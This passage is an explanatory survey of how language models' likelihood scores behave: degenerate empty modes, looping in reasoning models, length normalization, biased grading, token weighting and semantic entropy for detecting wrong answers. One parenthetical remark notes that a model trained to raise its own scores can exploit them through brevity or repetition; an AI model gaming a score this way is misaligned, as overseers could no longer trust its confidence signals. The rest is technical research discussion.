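If a short sentence has 20 valid translations and 10 possible bad outputs, the mode (the single most likely output) is a valid translation as long as less than a third of the data is noise. A scientific abstract might have 2¹⁰⁰ valid versions, in which case the mode is valid only if the noise stays below about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data. If one example in a trillion is noise, each bad output is about 10¹⁷ times as likely as any valid abstract, but sampling from the model would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion draws.

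Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors. Their combined probability is low, but there are so few of them that each is more probable than any single good text.

Searching for the most likely text removes scattered errors, as arithmetic slips mostly are, but magnifies errors that always take the same form, such as a popular myth. Suppose each word in a collection of 100-word stories has a 10 percent chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The most likely story has none, because at each word the correct spelling is more likely than any particular misspelling.

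### Exact searches in larger models

Yoshida and colleagues extended the exact search to models with up to 7 billion parameters. LLaMA-7B is a base model from Meta, and other developers made Alpaca and Guanaco by training it further on instructions and conversations.

| Model | Input | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese sentences to translate | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on short stories | Stories missing the last sentence | 28.7% |
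| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 user requests | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Same requests | 16% |
| Guanaco | Same requests | 7.7% |

The further training probably helped because its examples always contained a full response, but it didn't remove the problem. For 46 of the 1,000 requests, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

The translation model provides a test of the noise explanation. As the Chinese sentences got longer, the model gave the empty translation a lower probability, yet the empty translation was the mode more often. This makes sense if the number of valid translations grows quickly with length, so that each one's probability falls faster than the empty translation's. If longer sentences simply made the model more likely to stop immediately, the empty translation's probability would have risen.

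Yoshida and colleagues looked past the empty modes by searching for the most likely output of a given length, up to 12 tokens. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the overall mode was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most likely 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60, which made it about five times less likely than the empty output. They report that such modes were nearly always fluent and relevant when the length was sufficient. All 30 randomly selected story endings were grammatical and fitted the story.

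The translations in their random selection are a little more mixed. For a sentence about a steel company, the likeliest 10-token translation was the diplomatic title "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", which looks like another distractor, perhaps from official documents in the training data. The searches also stopped at 12 tokens, which is too short for most loops to develop. For longer outputs from LLaMA-7B, Yoshida and colleagues guided beam search with a classifier trained on a general quality score to recognize good responses. People preferred the guided outputs in 55 percent of comparisons and the ordinary ones in about 30 percent. The gain may come partly from selecting for general quality and not just from avoiding degenerate text.

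### Why short factual answers escape

Most of the requests for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode were for a fact with a single answer. The inequality above explains this. When only a few texts are valid, each keeps a large share of the probability, so it takes a lot of noise to make an invalid text more likely than the valid ones.

LLaMA-7B gave the empty string an average probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ (a geometric mean), which is a log-probability of −9.1. An answer must be more probable than this to be the mode. When the model was asked for the name of Google's email service, its mode was "Gmail", at −5.07. In a random selection of ten requests with non-empty modes, every mode had a log-probability of at least −8.6. If a longer answer's log-probability falls by 0.3 nats per token, it reaches −9.1 after about 30 tokens, even if every word is right. A road-trip plan has no chance of being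 the mode, because it has to be long and countless different plans would be acceptable.

A mode that avoids degeneracy can still be a fluent, confident error. Alpaca's mode for the first British instrumental to top the US charts was "Apache" by The Shadows, with a log-probability of −1.88, or about 15 percent for that exact sentence. The reference answer is "Telstar" by The Tornados. Guanaco's mode also named "Apache". For the words of House Lannister, a family in *Game of Thrones*, Guanaco gave the famous line about a Lannister always paying his debts, although the official motto is "Hear Me Roar". Its mode for whether the band Daft Punk was still together was "Yes, they are", though the band had split up in 2021. In at least the motto's case, the model seems to have assigned a higher probability to the popular answer than to the true one.

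### Model, data or goal

Researchers disagree about what causes degenerate modes. Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model, which they say fails to account for whether a translation conveys the meaning of its source. Changes in training also make a large difference. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) reports that empty modes nearly disappeared when developers dropped label smoothing and added artificial translation pairs to the training data. Label smoothing trains a model to reserve a little probability for every token in the vocabulary, including wrong ones.

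That result fits the noise explanation too, because label smoothing is in effect low-entropy noise that developers add on purpose. If the smoothing spreads 10 percent of the probability over 32,000 tokens, the end marker gets about 3 × 10⁻⁶ at the start of every translation. A good 40-token translation at 0.4 nats per token gets only 10⁻⁷. A model that learned this target perfectly would therefore give the empty translation a higher probability than the good one.

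Yoshida and colleagues accept that noise doesn't explain every case. Their story model gave the empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in ten thousand, although its training stories were quite clean. They attribute this to model error, probably left over from GPT-2's original training. They show that a perfect model can have a bad mode, but finding out why a real model has one requires comparing the probability it gives the bad output with that output's frequency in the data.

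Holtzman and colleagues think that maximizing likelihood is the wrong goal for open-ended text, however good the model. People avoid stating the obvious, so human writing is never as predictable as it could be, and they doubt that larger models trained in the same way would change this. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) uses decision theory to make the same point. Choosing the most likely text is optimal if exactly one text counts as a success and all others are equal failures. That scoring doesn't suit an essay, which could have thousands of almost equally good versions. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead draws samples from the model and picks the text most similar to them on average. An empty string has little in common with the other samples, so it should rarely be chosen.

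I put most weight on the goal, since the noise argument and the decision-theoretic argument both hold even for a perfect model. But neither is a strong argument against the mode when a question has one short answer, because all-or-nothing scoring is then roughly what an overseer wants.

### Loops and failed searches in newer models

Users of today's chatbots seldom see anything close to a mode. According to Aboulalaâ, beam search had disappeared from conversational systems by 2026, and these systems now normally sample with a temperature and a nucleus cutoff. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still recommends beam search for tasks with a fairly predictable output length, such as translation. Several leading models now allow only default sampling settings, so outsiders can't run them with greedy decoding. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from open models and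 from greedy decoding, which only loosely approximates the mode.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, still loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if a 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive tokens or words) appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76 percent of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37 percent. Models looped more on harder problems. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models rarely looped.

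OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from the outputs of a larger model, QwQ-32B. The student looped in 30 percent of its greedy responses and the teacher in 4 percent. If the student had learned the teacher's distribution perfectly, it would loop no more than the teacher, so most of its loops must come from errors in learning.

Pipis and colleagues suggest how such errors arise. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. A student that can't tell the correct step from four similar ones minimizes its training loss by giving each of the five a probability of 0.14. Going back is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3, which makes it the student's most likely step. Greedy decoding would therefore make progress with the teacher's probabilities but go back every time with the student's. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern in small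 transformers trained to find paths through a graph.

Raising the temperature removes most loops, though the students' responses stay longer than the teacher's. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that model providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops. Sampling doesn't prevent loops entirely. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text in 6.8 percent of outputs when models wrote without the usual chat formatting. The rate was 1.9 percent for DeepSeek models and 10.3 percent for Qwen models. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents a case in Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, but calls such cases uncommon. Training can reduce the rate further. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) cut it by up to 87.6 percent in models that transcribe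 documents by using looping outputs as examples of what to avoid.

Searching for likely text is useful for finding passages that a model has memorized almost word for word, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) does. High likelihood is the right signal for this task because it shows that the model has learned the text, whether or not the text is true.

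Searching for the most likely text has worked less well for finding correct reasoning. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) applied beam search to whole reasoning steps on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. With a beam width of k, the search generates k possible next steps for each of k partial solutions and keeps the best k of the resulting k² candidates. Scoring candidates by the model's own perplexity, with a width of 4, changed the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by about 0.1 points. It lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 5.4 points and a Mistral model's by 3.9. The Llama result had a standard error of 3.4 points, so the harm is uncertain, but there was no sign of a benefit. When a separately trained model scored each step for correctness, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral.

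Their explanation is that picking the top score favors wrong steps that score well by chance. Suppose each score is a step's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and only one of n candidates is correct. Noise raises the score of the best-looking wrong candidate by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), because it is the highest of many. With 16 candidates this is 2.3σ, so the correct step has to be better by more than that to win reliably, and the required margin grows as the search widens. Perplexity seems to be too noisy a measure of correctness to provide that margin. Zenn and Geiping likewise found that decoding methods that move toward the mode, including power sampling and picking the likeliest of N samples, don't reliably improve accuracy.

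## How length distorts likelihood scores, with and without normalization

Sequence likelihood penalizes length regardless of the text's quality, which is partly why an empty translation can be a model's most likely output. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes this penalty but introduces other distortions. Which score ranks answers better depends largely on whether length is related to correctness.

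### What the sum and the mean reward

If a text has n tokens and each lowers the log-probability by c nats on average, its total log-probability is −c × n and its mean log-probability per token is −c. A text twice as long as another has the same total only if its tokens lower the log-probability by half as much on average. The mean depends only on how predictable the tokens are on average.

The two scores can disagree about a pair of answers (leaving end markers aside):

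| Answer | Probability of each token | Likelihood | Log-probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Twelve tokens | 0.95 | 0.54 | −0.62 | −0.05 |

The short answer has the higher sum, but the long one has the higher mean. If the long answer had nine tokens instead of twelve, its likelihood would be 0.63 and it would score higher on both. Neither score is always right. If each probability were the chance that the token is correct, and all twelve had to be correct, the short answer would be safer. If eleven of the twelve tokens only affect the wording, the long answer deserves more trust.

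The mean log-probability can also hide an error. Suppose nineteen tokens in a 20-token sentence have a probability of 0.99 and one, the name of a city, has 0.1. The sentence's likelihood is 0.083, but its mean log-probability is −0.125, which corresponds to a geometric average of 0.88 per token. A correct sentence with a probability of 0.85 at every token would score worse. If the model adds 80 more tokens at 0.99, the average rises to 0.97, although the city's probability is still 0.1. The summed log-probability helps identify the doubtful name only when the texts being compared are of similar length, because a correct 250-token text at 0.99 per token also has a likelihood of about 0.08.

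Short texts also have noisier means. If the costs of individual tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the mean of 4 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the mean of 100 tokens has one of 0.1. Both the best and the worst means in a collection will therefore tend to belong to short texts, even if length has no connection with quality. (Training a model to raise its own scores can exploit such weaknesses, through brevity or repetition.)

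### How normalization became standard

Malinin and Gales argued in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) that a distribution over long sequences can have higher entropy than one over short sequences, so uncertainties can be compared only per token. Later work on language models widely adopted this per-token comparison.

They tested it on ten translation models and six speech-recognition models. The models in each group differed only in their random starting point. They sorted the outputs by uncertainty, replaced the most uncertain ones with human references and tracked how fast the average quality improved. The prediction rejection ratio, which summarizes the result, is 0 for a score that does no better than random replacement and 100 for one that ranks the outputs perfectly.

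| Task | Log-probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clear speech | 56.3 | 68.5 |
| Audiobooks, difficult speech | 54.4 | 76.0 |
| Recorded meetings | 26.6 | 66.8 |
| English–German news translation | 30.7 | 46.6 |

These are large gains, but the quality measure for speech favors the mean. Malinin and Gales graded transcripts by word error rate, which is the number of errors divided by the number of words, so a 100-word transcript with two errors scores better than a 10-word transcript with one. A score that measures uncertainty per word is naturally good at predicting errors per word, but it may not be good at predicting whether a transcript is free of errors.

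Malinin and Gales also found a case where normalization made the scores worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When they gave the English–German models French sentences, the models tended to copy the French words into the output with high confidence. The uncertainty computed from the models' log-probabilities separated French inputs from English ones with an AUROC of 0.51 without normalization and 0.22 with it. An AUROC of 0.22 means that the models usually looked more certain about the French inputs than the English ones. Normalization also lowered the AUROC of the best measure of disagreement between the ten models, from 0.88 to 0.80.

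Their likely explanation is that a longer sentence is more likely to contain a token that the models fail to copy. The models disagree strongly about such a token, and dividing by the length dilutes that disagreement, much as it hid the doubtful city above. They describe French as the only exception, but their results for German inputs are more mixed. Normalization improved the measures of disagreement there but slightly lowered the AUROC of the log-probabilities, from 0.37 to 0.35.

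### Correcting for length in translation

Normalization doesn't make a score independent of length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, had Llama 3.1 8B translate 2,000 sentences from each of eight collections into English. They rescaled both output length and each uncertainty score, then fitted a straight line to the score as a function of length. A positive slope means longer translations tend to get higher uncertainty scores.

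| Measure | Range of slopes across the eight collections |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty from the log-probability | 0.33 to 0.52 |
| Uncertainty from the mean log-probability | −0.09 to −0.01 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.14 to −0.08 |
| Translation quality, by three automatic metrics | −0.18 to 0.09 |

Longer translations look more certain when scored by mean log-probability (which Vashurin and colleagues call perplexity) or by mean token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution averaged over all positions. Summing the log-probabilities instead makes longer translations look much less certain.

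Translation quality changes far less with length than the sum does. Vashurin and colleagues describe most of the quality slopes as statistically insignificant, but 14 of the 24 they list for this model are significant, and several are as large as the slopes for the mean. Their evidence against the sum is therefore much stronger than their evidence against the mean.

A simple model could explain why the two scores err in opposite directions. Suppose each token in a translation adds 0.3 nats of negative log-likelihood, and the opening adds an extra 2 nats because many openings are acceptable, which makes it hard to predict. The total for n tokens is 2 + 0.3n, which rises from 3.5 nats for 5 tokens to 14 nats for 40. The average per token is 0.3 + 2/n, which falls from 0.70 to 0.35 nats. Dividing by n spreads the extra 2 nats over more tokens in a long translation, so it scores better even though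 the rest of its text is no more predictable.

Vashurin and colleagues correct for this with a regression. They estimate the usual uncertainty at length n, û = αn + β, from a set of outputs, which need no labels. The corrected score is the actual uncertainty minus the usual uncertainty, u − û. With the invented figures above, a 40-token translation with an uncertainty of 17 nats is 3 nats above the usual for its length, and a 5-token translation with 5.5 nats is 2 nats above. The correction therefore ranks the long translation as more doubtful, whereas the mean ranks the short one as more doubtful, at 1.10 nats per token compared with 0.43.

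Subtracting the length trend û from the uncertainty score u would discard useful information in tasks where quality depends on length. For those tasks, the method also fits a line to the quality of labeled outputs, q̂ = δn + γ, where n is length, and uses u − û − q̂ as the score. If quality falls with length, δ is negative, so subtracting q̂ raises the uncertainty scores of long outputs again. Because the formula combines quality and uncertainty, the result depends on the scales of both.

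They evaluated the correction with the prediction rejection ratio, this time on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three models and eight translation collections, the correction raised the ratio for the log-probability by an average of 0.09 under two of the quality metrics and 0.18 under the third. The ratio for the mean log-probability rose by between 0.02 and 0.05. On Finnish, the correction raised the ratio for Llama's log-probability from 0.19 to 0.47 under one metric, but the mean log-probability already scored 0.52 and didn't improve. The corrected mean token entropy scored best in most collections. Curved fits didn't consistently improve the results further.

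To use this method, an overseer needs to fit the line to a sample of outputs from the same model and task. They also need to know beforehand whether quality depends on length, which they need labels to find out.

### Where length is evidence of difficulty

In mathematics, longer solutions are wrong more often. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Vashurin and colleagues found that the accuracy of Llama's solutions fell with length (slope −0.28). Uncertainty from the summed log-probability correctly rose with length (0.42), but uncertainty from the per-token mean fell (−0.11), so longer solutions looked more certain per token despite being less accurate. The regression correction barely changed the ratio for Llama's summed log-probability (0.32 to 0.33). It raised the ratio for the mean from 0.30 to 0.38, mostly by restoring a length trend that the sum already had.

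The effect is much larger on harder problems. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, had models solve problems from three mathematics collections and compared scores with and without length normalization. They also included a baseline that ignores the model's probabilities and trusts shorter solutions more. These are the AUROCs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

| Problems | Mean log-probability | Log-probability | Length alone |
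|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 0.690 | 0.737 | 0.657 |
| MATH500 (competitions) | 0.554 | 0.794 | 0.763 |
| DeepScaleR (harder, mixed sources) | 0.538 | 0.826 | 0.787 |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama showed the same pattern. On MATH500, its AUROC was 0.554 with the mean and 0.814 with the sum. The mean was barely better than chance for both models on the two harder collections, but a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.684 with it on MATH500.

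Summed log-probability did well in these tests, but token count did nearly as well. On MATH500, the 1-billion-parameter model's log-probability beat token count by only 0.03 AUROC. Token count alone provides most of the performance behind an AUROC of 0.79, so an overseer who sees that score might overestimate how much the model's probabilities reveal about its errors.

Self-Certainty, another score in the comparison, measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, so a higher value means more confidence. On MATH500, its AUROC was 0.712 when averaged over tokens but 0.238 when summed, because every extra token adds to the total and the longest solutions score highest. Reversing the order of the summed scores would give 0.762, almost exactly the 0.763 for length alone. The same match appears in the other two collections, so the summed score in effect measures length.

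The choice of baseline also affects how good new methods look. TokUR, which Zhang and colleagues propose, adds small random changes to a model's weights and sums the resulting uncertainty over all tokens. It scored 0.806 on MATH500. That is about 25 points above the averaged log-probability (0.554), the baseline in the main comparison, but only about one point above the summed log-probability (0.794).

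The translation and mathematics results don't conflict, because length relates to errors differently in the two tasks. The source sentence largely determines the length of a translation, and a long sentence isn't necessarily hard to translate. A long solution often means that the problem needed many steps or that the model had trouble with it, and both make an error more likely. Length is therefore mostly noise in a likelihood score for translations, but it carries some information about correctness in a score for solutions.

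How people grade the two tasks also matters. Suppose each step of a solution is right with probability 0.98, and one mistake spoils the final answer. A 5-step solution is then right 90 percent of the time and a 30-step solution 55 percent of the time. The average per step is the same for both, so only the product distinguishes them. A translation with one awkward phrase in 30 is still good, so an average describes its quality better than a product. This argument supports using the sum of log probabilities for all-or-nothing grading only to the extent that token probabilities reflect the chance of a mistake. In practice, the sum also penalizes harmless choices of wording, which are more numerous in a long solution.

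Mean log-probability per token fails in an extreme way when a model gets stuck repeating the same text. Each repeated token has a probability close to 1, so a long loop pulls the mean toward zero and gives useless text a score that suggests high confidence. The summed log-probability doesn't rise as the loop continues, but it barely falls either. A length limit would catch such a response more reliably than either score.

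The AUROCs above compare solutions to different problems, so length can help by indicating which problems are hard. That advantage largely disappears when an overseer has to choose among several solutions to one problem. For that task, Zhang and colleagues normalized TokUR by length. The length signal also depends on how long the model's solutions usually are. If a developer trains the model to write shorter solutions, a threshold fitted to the old lengths will no longer separate hard problems from easy ones, even if accuracy stays the same.

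### When the grading has the same bias

A score that penalizes length can look better than it is if the grading also penalizes length. Many studies of question answering grade answers automatically with ROUGE-L, which compares an answer's words with a reference's. Its usual form combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference in order (precision) with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer in order (recall). If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/6, so it scores 2 × (1/6) / (1 + 1/6), or about 0.29. With the common threshold of 0.5, this correct answer counts as wrong.

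Suppose half of a model's answers are single words and half are six-word sentences, and 60 percent of each kind are right. Length then doesn't predict correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks every sentence wrong, only the correct single words count as right. Of the answers labeled wrong, five in seven are sentences and two in seven are single words. A score that favors shorter answers ranks every answer labeled right above the sentences and ties it with the wrong single words. Ties count half, so the apparent AUROC is 5/7 + 1/7, or 0.86. The AUROC of sequence likelihood would be inflated in the same way, because the sentences have more tokens and so tend to have lower likelihoods.

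Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that this happens in practice. They scored four models' answers to four sets of questions with eight measures of uncertainty, and graded the answers in seven ways. The ranking of the measures changed with the grading method. Baselines that used only the length of an answer were competitive when grading relied on matching words or comparing numerical representations of the text, but they came last when another language model judged the answers.

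Santilli and colleagues compared grading methods against human judgments of 450 answers, each rated by four people. Language-model judges agreed best with the human ratings. The usual ROUGE-L score depended strongly on answer length, and its agreement with people varied widely with the threshold. The recall-only version avoids the length penalty, but it agreed with people less well than the model judges did, and it rewards a model for listing several guesses.

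Random grading errors do less harm than errors that depend on length. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) derive in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that flipping each label with probability p changes an AUROC of A to A(1 − 2p) + p, which is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. With 10 percent of labels flipped, 0.80 becomes 0.74 and 0.60 becomes 0.58. Every AUROC moves toward chance, but the order stays the same. Errors that depend on length can change the order, and collecting more answers with the same grading doesn't correct it.

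Ielanskyi and colleagues find that length still has some value under better grading. They averaged the results over several model judges and counted how often each of 14 scores was among the best three. Answer length was in the top three 31 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for the mean log-probability and 37.5 percent for the log-probability of the greedy answer. When they picked the most favorable grading for each score, the figures rose to 56, 44 and 69 percent. Biased grading therefore explains part of length's success in question answering, but probably not all of it. Models may write longer answers when they don't know the right one. The disagreement with Santilli and colleagues could also come from the choice of models and questions.

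The mathematics results are less vulnerable to this problem. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each final answer was numerically or symbolically equal to the reference, so the number of words before it did not directly affect the label. Length's strong performance in their tests most likely reflects a real property of the solutions.

### Weighting tokens by their meaning

A different remedy is to give more weight to the tokens that matter for the answer. The mean log-probability gives each of L tokens a weight of 1/L, so in "Mars is known as the Red Planet" the name that answers the question counts no more than "as". Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, replace these equal weights. Their score is

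MARS = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × p_L^w_L, with wₗ = 1/(2L) + uₗ/2.

Here pₗ is the probability of token l, uₗ is its importance, and the importances sum to 1. The logarithm of the score is therefore the average of the ordinary mean log-probability and the importance-weighted mean.

Bakman and colleagues measure each phrase's importance by removing it from the answer. A separate model, originally built to compare answers with references, then estimates whether the shortened answer is still equivalent to the full one. The more the removal changes the meaning, the more importance the phrase gets, and this importance is divided equally among its tokens. Repeating this for every phrase is slow, so they trained a small model with 110 million parameters to estimate all the importances in one pass.

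In the 20-token sentence with one doubtful city, the ordinary mean corresponds to a probability of 0.88 per token. If the importance model assigns all the importance to the city's name, the name's weight is 1/40 + 1/2 = 0.525, and the MARS score is about 0.30. If it assigns half the importance to the name, the score is about 0.53. Both scores are well below 0.88, so they reflect the doubt about the city, but this depends on the importance model identifying the token that matters.

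Bakman and colleagues tested MARS with five models on three sets of factual questions, with GPT-3.5 judging the answers. MARS raised the AUROC of the length-normalized likelihood by 2.8 points on average and by 5.8 at most. For Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.751. The gain was much smaller on 415 medical questions, from 0.624 to 0.629. Bakman and colleagues suggest that medical answers need explanations over several sentences, which makes them harder for probability-based scores in general.

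Some tokens within a name are also more informative than others. After "Shake", the token "speare" is almost certain, so its probability is little help in judging whether Shakespeare is the right answer. When Bakman and colleagues gave all of a phrase's importance to its most predictable token, the AUROC for Llama 2 on trivia fell from 0.751 to 0.699, slightly below that of the ordinary mean. Giving it all to the least predictable token worked as well as sharing it equally among the phrase's tokens.

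TokenSAR, which Duan, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023), drops the equal-weight half of the formula. It measures the relevance rₗ of a token as 1 minus the similarity between the answer with and without that token, read together with the question. The uncertainty score is

TokenSAR = −Σ (rₗ / Σ r) × log pₗ.

If half of the total relevance falls on the doubtful city, the score is 1.16 nats, which corresponds to a weighted average probability of about 0.31. But removing tokens one at a time can miss relevance that several tokens share. If an answer names the city twice, deleting either mention changes little, so both may get low weights. Bakman and colleagues found that their own method worked better with whole phrases than with single tokens.

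It is unclear how much the weighting helps under careful grading. In the comparison by Ielanskyi and colleagues, TokenSAR was among the best three scores 6 percent of the time, half as often as the plain mean. Both methods are still averages, because their weights add up to 1, so they discard the evidence that length provides in mathematics. A long derivation may also have no single phrase that determines whether it is correct, since an early slip in a routine step can make the answer wrong.

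Meaning-based weights can also make a choice of wording look like doubt about a fact. In the earlier example, "Canberra" had a probability of only 0.4 as the first token because the model was more likely to start with "It is". Both methods would put nearly all the weight on that 0.4, so the correct answer would seem doubtful.

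## Probability of a wording and probability of a meaning

Splitting an answer's probability among several wordings can also make a wrong answer the most likely text. Suppose a weak model gives these invented likelihoods to complete answers when asked for the capital of France:

| Text | Likelihood | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Lyon" | 0.25 | Lyon |
| "Paris" | 0.20 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 0.17 | Paris |
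| "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.13 | Paris |
| "Paris, France" | 0.10 | Paris |
| Everything else | 0.15 | Various |

"Lyon" is the most likely text even though Paris is the most likely answer, with a total probability of 0.60 across its wordings. In general, if a right answer has total probability R and k equally likely wordings, each wording has probability R/k. A wrong answer with only one wording, of probability W, is more likely than any of them whenever W > R/k. If R is 0.60 and W is 0.25, this happens when the right answer has three or more wordings.

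### Surface form competition

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem. In one of its examples, a multiple-choice question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The right option is "Whirlpool bath", but much of the probability goes to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. In another, GPT-3, OpenAI's large base model of 2020, assigns a higher probability to "USA" than to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but assigns a higher probability to "Canada" when the right option reads "U.S. of A."

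Their correction divides out how common a wording is:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral text).

The correction divides a wording's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:", without the question. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between question and answer. Suppose the question raises the probability of "Whirlpool bath" from 0.000001 to 0.0002 and that of "Puddle" from 0.00005 to 0.001. "Puddle" is still the more likely text, but the correction picks "Whirlpool bath" because the question makes it 200 times as likely, while it makes "Puddle" only 20 times as likely.

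By Bayes' rule, ranking the options this way is the same as ranking them by how likely each one makes the question. The question's wording is the same for every option, so the right option no longer ranks lower because its own wording is rare.

Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 13 collections of questions, without giving the models any worked examples in most tests. These are accuracies for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3:

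| Test | Log-probability | Mean log-probability | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The correction lowers accuracy when the probability of the wording itself helps identify the right answer. Many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases. In HellaSwag, the wrong options are machine-written and often odd even out of context, which lowers their mean log-probability.

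To check that competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each of the two options. In one case, the model gave "it was 3:30AM" a probability about 55 times lower than "it was 3 AM" as the reason a bar closed, but it gave the closing the same probability after either time. The overall result is less clear. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of plain likelihood, reversing the questions should have raised it. Accuracy rose for four of eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for one. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden part of the gain.

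Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that competition between wordings can't change a model's choice if the total probability of all unlisted texts is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for unlisted texts. Even if all of those texts meant "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45. When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5 percent of instruction-tuned models' choices.

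However, putting more probability on the listed options didn't always improve accuracy. Listing them substantially lowered the accuracy of two base models, OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3. For models that did improve when the options were listed, the pointwise mutual information score usually did worse than plain likelihood. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that this score penalizes answers that are correct for many other questions. The ratio can also exceed 1, so an overseer can't read it as the probability that an answer is correct.

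### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

An overseer who reads free-form answers has no list of options and can't write down every wording, but can sample. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used samples to define semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's distribution over meanings:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A separate language model judges this with the question in view, because "Paris" on its own doesn't state anything.
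3. Add up the likelihoods in each group to get p(c), the probability of meaning c.
4. Compute the entropy −Σ p(c) log p(c).

In their example, the likelihoods are 0.5 for "Paris", 0.4 for "It's Paris" and 0.1 for "London". The entropy is 0.94 nats over texts but only 0.33 over meanings, because the first two answers mean the same thing. If the second answer were "Rome", both entropies would be 0.94.

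In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the right protein variant in one sample and the wrong one in the next. They sampled ten answers per question from six instruction-tuned models on five question datasets. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. The average was 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

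A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group as p(c) instead of the likelihoods. It did about as well, so an overseer doesn't need access to token probabilities. For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues split each of 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then measured semantic entropy over new answers to those questions. Resampling whole sentences would have mixed uncertainty about a fact with uncertainty about which fact to mention next.

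Results from newer tests are less consistent. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 scores, using several model judges for grading. Semantic entropy with length-normalized likelihoods ranked in the top three in 56 percent of cases, more often than any other score. Without normalization, it did so in only 12.5 percent.

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. They tested three instruction-tuned models on three collections of factual questions. Semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.61, and plain sequence likelihood did better in eight of the nine cases. Their implementation may explain some of this. When they used labeled answers to fit a curve to one model's semantic entropy, the AUROC on science questions rose from 0.44 to 0.69. Reversing the ranking would have raised it only to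 0.56, so the score contained information about correctness, but neither high nor low values consistently meant an error.

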